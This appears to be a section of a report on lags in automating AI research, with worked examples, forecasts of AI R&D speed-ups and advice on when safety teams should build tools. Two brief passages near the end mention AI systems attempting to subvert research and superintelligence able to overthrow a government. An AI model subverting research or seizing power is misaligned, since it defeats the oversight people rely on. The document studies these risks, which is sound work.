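Most projects need both kinds of checking. Suppose that half of the 60 hours in the example goes to reruns, code and statistics, and the other half to judging what the result means. If AI does the first half ten times faster, checking takes 33 hours and the whole project takes 83, a speed-up of 2.4. If judgement also takes twice as long, because the reviewer knows the agents' work less well, the project takes 113 hours and the speed-up falls back to about 1.8. Even if judgement took no longer than before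 and all the other work became instant, the project would still need 40 hours of design and 30 of judgement, which limits the speed-up to 2.9.

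## What a lag would do to forecasts and to the timing of investment

If a research group needs months to build tools, learn to use agents and check the agents' results, its present output is a poor guide to its output next year. Forecasters can then misjudge how fast alignment research will progress, and managers can invest at the wrong time.

### Misreading one group

Suppose the twenty researchers in the earlier example build their tools for two quarters and then take two more to learn to use them fully. Before this, they finished 20 studies a quarter. Over the next five quarters they finish 15, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and they stay at 30 after that. The table shows how simple forecasts about this group go wrong.

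| When the forecaster looks | What the forecaster sees | Forecast for a year later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the second quarter | Output has settled at 15 | 15 | 30 |
| End of the fifth quarter | Output is rising by 5 a quarter | 50 | 30 |
| End of the fifth quarter, if a third of the studies are wrong | The group finishes 30 studies | 30 | 20 sound studies |

The forecast of 15 assumes that a period of building is permanent, and the forecast of 50 assumes that a recovery will continue. Checking the studies would have prevented the last mistake, which is treating the volume of research as progress.

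The size of the measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Output doubles from its lowest point, but it is only 1.5 times what it was before the agents were introduced. Anthropic's safety policy partly avoids this problem by using a baseline that a dip during adoption can't lower. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

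The volume of AI-written work can overstate productivity gains even when none of the work is wrong. Redwood Research made this point about the figure that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. People use AI to produce a lot of low-value code that takes little effort, which raises AI's share of the code much more than it raises output. Suppose engineers go on writing 1,000 useful lines a week and have AI add 9,000 lines of minor tools, together worth as much as 200 useful lines. AI then writes 90% of the code, but output rises by only 20%.

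### Greenblatt's small speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *My picture of the present in AI*, from April, describes the method. Greenblatt started with an estimate that AI made research engineering 1.6 times as fast at the leading companies, then scaled it down because engineering is only part of research labour and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. Greenblatt's estimate of the overall speed-up for April was a factor of 1.15 to 1.2.

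A simple calculation gives a similar result. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up all labour 1.6 times makes algorithms improve √1.6, or about 1.26, times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, overall progress is about 1.19 times as fast. The speed-up would be somewhat lower if only engineering got faster.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 already includes some gains from complementary investment, but an estimate of the current speed-up leaves out gains that haven't arrived yet. For example, the time a team spends building a harness lowers the estimate today, though the finished harness will raise it later.

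That omission probably isn't large enough to explain how far the forecast fell short. The engineering speed-up grew from 1.4 to 1.6 between January and April. At that rate it would have reached about 2.4 by the end of 2026, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4 in the simple calculation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimate for Anthropic into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. The simple calculation gives that figure only if labour is four times as fast. However, METR's range is wide enough that Greenblatt's upper figure could still be right.

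Greenblatt has also described a different mistake, which was to underestimate what AI models could do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that AI could handle easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's test suite suggested, while Greenblatt had expected about 4 times. As a result, Greenblatt went from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress. Because the error was about capability, the low forecast is weak evidence that productivity was at the bottom of a J-curve.

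### Todd's line to the end of 2027

In November 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data on AI research. His projection, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and "plausibly near full automation" by the end of the year. Todd notes that other methods give similar dates.

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. But part of a recent rise may be a one-time gain from teams finishing tools they began earlier. Suppose agents' share of a lab's research tasks rose from 20% to 50% in a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in another 20 months. If half the rise was a one-time gain, it would take 40 months, and longer still if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. A lag can also make the forecast too low, if many teams are still building tools and will see the gains later.

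Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had been more cautious and thought it too early to say whether Mythos Preview marked a faster trend. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and might just have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large training run, which brings later progress forward but can't be repeated at the same rate. Todd wanted to see whether the next one or two large releases were also above the trend. That is a sensible test for a fluke but a weaker one for a rebound, because a company that takes a year to work through its adoption could release several above-trend models before it slows down.

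Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic assessment, shows how much depends on the size of the acceleration. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and only part of that progress comes from better algorithms, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to perhaps ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

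The calculation squares the speed-up in algorithms, so it magnifies any error in the baseline. As in the earlier example, a dip in the comparison period could make a true overall speed-up of 1.6 look like 2. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, correcting for that dip lowers the implied speed-up for researchers, before Cotra's last adjustment, from about 5.9 to 3.4. A forecaster who expects the acceleration to compound would get quite different dates from these two figures. Without evidence of such a dip at Anthropic, forecasters have reason to widen their ranges but not to move their dates later.

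METR's estimate has already moved forecasts a long way. Among Lifland and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, and the others had expected it later. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Forecasters had some reason to distrust their older, slower forecasts. Cotra's mid-January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later, according to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). But forecasters who have just guessed too low can easily overcorrect by extrapolating from the steepest part of the curve.

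### Capabilities first, safety later

The January 2026 forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares research fields instead of predicting dates. Its author expects AI to speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. The author rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up, and blended these ratings with ones from three AI models. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Building scaffolding for agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. The main exception within capabilities research was improving algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, which scored only 5.37 because it needs so much computing power.

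The two factors that together have more than half the weight in the model nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers get much clearer feedback on whether an idea worked, but safety researchers depend much less on scarce computing power. If computing power had twice its weight, the averages would be almost tied, at 6.00 and 5.85. The author says the conclusions are sensitive to the weights and asks readers to take them lightly.

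The model contains almost nothing about lags. It rates how well a kind of work suits AI, and leaves out human bottlenecks and the effects of partial automation. Only the factor for companies' incentives, which has about 6% of the weight, reflects how much effort they will put into setting up agents. Adding lags would probably strengthen the forecast, because safety teams have fewer ready-made tests and need more judgement to check results. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that companies already have benchmarks for AI that improves AI, and that some data firms sell training tasks for it. Safety researchers have to build more of their own.

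One reader of the forecast objected that as models improve, capabilities researchers will have to test them on tasks that take weeks or months, so each experiment will take longer to give a result. Many alignment experiments, the reader argued, could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The forecaster was willing to defer to this reader on task length but thought feedback mattered more.

Unequal lags do damage even if both fields end up with the same speed-up. Suppose each makes one unit of progress a quarter, and AI eventually triples both. Capabilities research gets its speed-up after two quarters and alignment research after six. The lead that capabilities research gains is

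(*s* − 1) × (*difference between the lags*)

where *s* is the final speed-up. Here it is 2 × 4, or 8 units, which is two years of progress at the old pace. The lead stops growing after six quarters, but it never shrinks unless alignment research becomes the faster of the two.

With larger speed-ups, even a short lag can create a large gap in progress. The January forecast describes a scenario in which capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. During those two years, capabilities researchers would make 20 years of progress at the old pace and alignment researchers two. Alignment research doesn't have to match capabilities research year for year, so nobody knows how dangerous an 18-year gap would be. But companies could build several generations of more capable models before the tools for studying them sped up alignment research.

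The forecast's author suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capabilities research. At a tenfold speed-up, that month would give them nine extra months of progress at the old pace, if they could use the model well from the first day. A team that needed the month to adapt its tools would gain almost nothing from the head start except practice.

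Lags may also differ within alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual work, in which researchers decide what they are aiming for and how to measure it. Running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as capabilities research, so AI will probably automate both at about the same time. The experiments by Chen and colleagues on failures that already had benchmarks fit this view. AI will probably automate conceptual work later, so a company could run thousands of alignment experiments before anyone had worked out which metrics the agents should improve.

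### Signs that appear before the payoff

A company can look for evidence that a dip is temporary before output recovers, because several of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would change earlier. One uses software to record how much time researchers spend setting up tools, directing agents and reviewing the agents' work. The time spent setting up tools should rise and then fall if the group is making a one-off investment. If it stays high, the group has permanently added to its workload.

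For defects, Chan and colleagues would also record how serious each one was and when somebody found it. The date matters because new studies look cleaner than old ones when people have had less time to find their errors. Suppose 30% of a group's studies contain a serious error, and each quarter people find a third of the errors that remain. After one quarter, 10% of the studies are known to contain a serious error. After four, 24% are. A manager who compared this quarter's studies with last year's would see an improvement even though the true error rate hadn't changed, so the comparison has to count only errors found within the same time after each study was finished. Chan and colleagues also warn that present methods of review may catch human errors better than AI errors.

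The table shows what these records would probably look like over the first few quarters.

| Record | Temporary dip | Lasting fall | False boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on tools | Rises, then falls | Stays high, or falls without any gain | Low throughout |
| Review time per study | Falls as people learn | Level or rising | Falls because people skip it |
| Defects in studies of the same age and amount of review | Level or falling | Level or rising | Rising |

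To find out whether safety teams have a longer lag than capabilities teams, a company would have to keep separate records for each. Chan and colleagues think the easiest methods are to compare agents' scores on the two kinds of research task and to ask both kinds of team how much AI helps them. Staff tend to overstate the gain, but if both kinds of team overstate it by a similar amount, the difference between their answers could still be useful. Randomised comparisons would be more reliable but take much more effort.

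CSET distinguishes leading indicators, such as benchmark scores, from trailing ones, such as how a company uses its agents. Comparing them gives a rough idea of the lag. If agents' scores on safety research tasks rise sharply but safety researchers spend their time as before, the team either hasn't adapted yet or has found that the higher scores don't mean more help with its work. A short trial on a few real tasks could help show which explanation is right.

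People who believe in lags can also dismiss any evidence that an investment is bad. CSET found that people who expect fast AI progress tend to see an obstacle as temporary, while people who expect slow progress tend to see a recent success as a special case. The group can best guard against this by writing down its expectations before it starts. The twenty researchers might set a target of finishing at least 25 studies by the fourth quarter, with no rise in defects, and agree to reconsider the project if they miss it.

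### Build now, or wait for better models

The January forecast recommends that safety researchers build tools for automated research now. Many small problems appear only when people try to automate their work, and solving them takes repeated attempts. The forecast cites a proposal by Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, for research pipelines that can take each new model. If that works, most of the investment remains useful when the model changes. While agents' mistakes are still relatively easy to catch, groups would also learn which decisions they can delegate. The forecast acknowledges that some of these tools would speed up capabilities research too, but predicts that safety research would gain more.

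One reason to wait is that the tools keep getting easier to build. In METR's pilot, a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast at one research task, and building a harness may speed up in a similar way. Some tools also go out of date, as Zhou and colleagues found with Athanor's forms and approvals. In the twenty-researcher example, though, even tools that last a single quarter make up for the studies lost to building them. And if capabilities researchers will build excellent tools for running experiments anyway, alignment researchers could borrow them. Cotton-Barratt therefore doesn't treat faster automation of alignment experiments as a priority, and would rather people worked on what complements it, especially better measures of alignment.

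The January forecast also recommends better benchmarks and detailed research proposals, and suggests leaving engineering-heavy work to AI systems that will soon do it well. The positions therefore differ mostly over harnesses and other software for running experiments. A good benchmark stays useful when the model changes, at least until models score too highly on it.

### The twenty researchers choose a date

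In the simplest version of the example, the group uses its new tools perfectly from the first day. If five researchers start building the tools now, the group finishes 15 studies in each of the first two quarters and 30 in every later one. Over *T* quarters, where *T* is at least 3, it finishes 10*T* − 30 more studies than it would have without the tools.

Suppose new models will arrive next quarter and halve the building time. If the group waits for them, it finishes 20 studies in the first quarter, 15 in the second, and 30 in each quarter after that. It gains 10*T* − 25 studies, five more than if it had started now, because the tools are ready on the same date and the group gives up five studies to build them instead of ten. If the new models take two quarters to arrive, the gain is only 10*T* − 35, because the group still saves five studies on building but loses ten by getting its tools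 a quarter late.

In general, if the group waits *W* quarters and then builds for *b* quarters, it gains

10*T* − 10*W* − 15*b*

studies. Each quarter of waiting costs the ten extra studies that finished tools would have brought. Each quarter of building costs those ten and five more, because a quarter of the staff are away from research. With the building time halved, waiting pays only if it delays the finished tools by less than half a quarter. Even if future models could build everything instantly and for nothing, the group shouldn't wait more than three quarters for them.

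The new models may also be late or disappointing. If the group waits a quarter and nothing useful arrives, it still has to build for two quarters and gains only 10*T* − 40. Waiting one quarter therefore has the higher expected gain only if the chance of the improvement is above two in three.

The group may be able to combine the two plans. Suppose next quarter's models halve the work because they can write the harness unaided, while people still have to write the benchmarks. Five researchers can spend the first quarter on benchmarks and have the new models write the harness as soon as they arrive. The group finishes 15 studies in the first quarter and 30 in each quarter after that, for a gain of 10*T* − 15. This is a larger gain than it would get from building everything now or from waiting, and the plan follows Cotton-Barratt's advice to work on what the agents will need from people. The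 plan depends on guessing correctly which half of the work the models will take over.

### A deadline before break-even

All these gains depend on having enough time to collect them. The table shows how many more studies each plan yields by a deadline than working without tools.

| Plan | Deadline after 2 quarters | After 3 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | −10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
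| Wait one quarter, then build | −5 | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| Wait two quarters, then build | 0 | −5 | 5 | 45 |
| Benchmarks now, harness from next quarter's models | 5 | 15 | 25 | 65 |

A company that needs safety evidence for a release in six months should be wary of starting a large project to build tools, because it would have ten fewer studies when it had to decide whether to release.

Longer deadlines are harder to plan for because nobody knows when they fall. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center puts a one-in-three chance on superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nobody slows down. With the slower learning described at the start of this section, the twenty researchers would be five studies behind after one year and 35 ahead after two. If the deadline has a one-in-three chance of falling after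 one year and otherwise falls after two, building gains about 22 studies on average. Building would lose on average only if a study were worth more than 14 times as much in the one-year case as in the two-year case. Since help that comes too late is worth nothing, some people may believe a study is worth that much more in the one-year case.

The timing of the studies may also matter more than their total number. A group with a deadline after three quarters finishes 60 studies whether or not it builds tools, if its members need no time to learn. With tools, it finishes 30 of them in the last quarter instead of 20. If the company doesn't train its final model until that quarter, only those studies can examine it, so building tools gives the group 10 more studies that can do so before the deadline.

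### What a lab, a funder and a government can change

A lab controls more of this than anyone else. It can give its safety teams early access to new models, reserve computing power for them, and keep a few researchers on urgent studies while the others build tools. It can also postpone a release. In an extra quarter, the twenty researchers would finish 30 studies if their tools are ready, 20 if they never built any, and 15 if they are still building them. Investing early therefore makes a later delay more valuable. The managers who set the release date need to know how far the tools have come, which they can't judge from the number of finished studies.

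An outside funder mostly decides how long a group can look unproductive. If the twenty researchers have a one-year grant and a review after six months, the reviewer sees 30 studies instead of 40. They could finish 90 by the end of the year instead of 80, but only if the reviewer lets them continue. The funder could agree with the group beforehand on what should work by the sixth month, such as a set of checked benchmarks that other groups can run. It could also pay for temporary staff to do the building so that the research doesn't stop. Shared benchmarks and records of failed experiments are especially worth funding, because a single group has little reason to pay for something that helps everyone else.

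Governments can't see most of these lags. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report some measures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These include how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research budgets they spend on it, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and any attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Such reports would help a government follow automation in general, but they would not show that safety teams were off to a slower start than capabilities teams unless companies reported the two separately. CSET notes that AI might automate research inside companies well before it has large effects outside them, which could give governments time to respond. To use that time, governments would need to know that the automation had begun.

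A government can also change the deadline. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to hold back AI development as a separate source of security, alongside progress on safety and the ability to judge risks. Restraint would give alignment researchers more quarters to benefit from their investment, but their output might look disappointing in the first of those quarters. If a government imposed a six-month pause and the twenty researchers used it to build their tools, they would finish ten fewer studies than usual during the pause but could work 1.5 times as fast when it ended.
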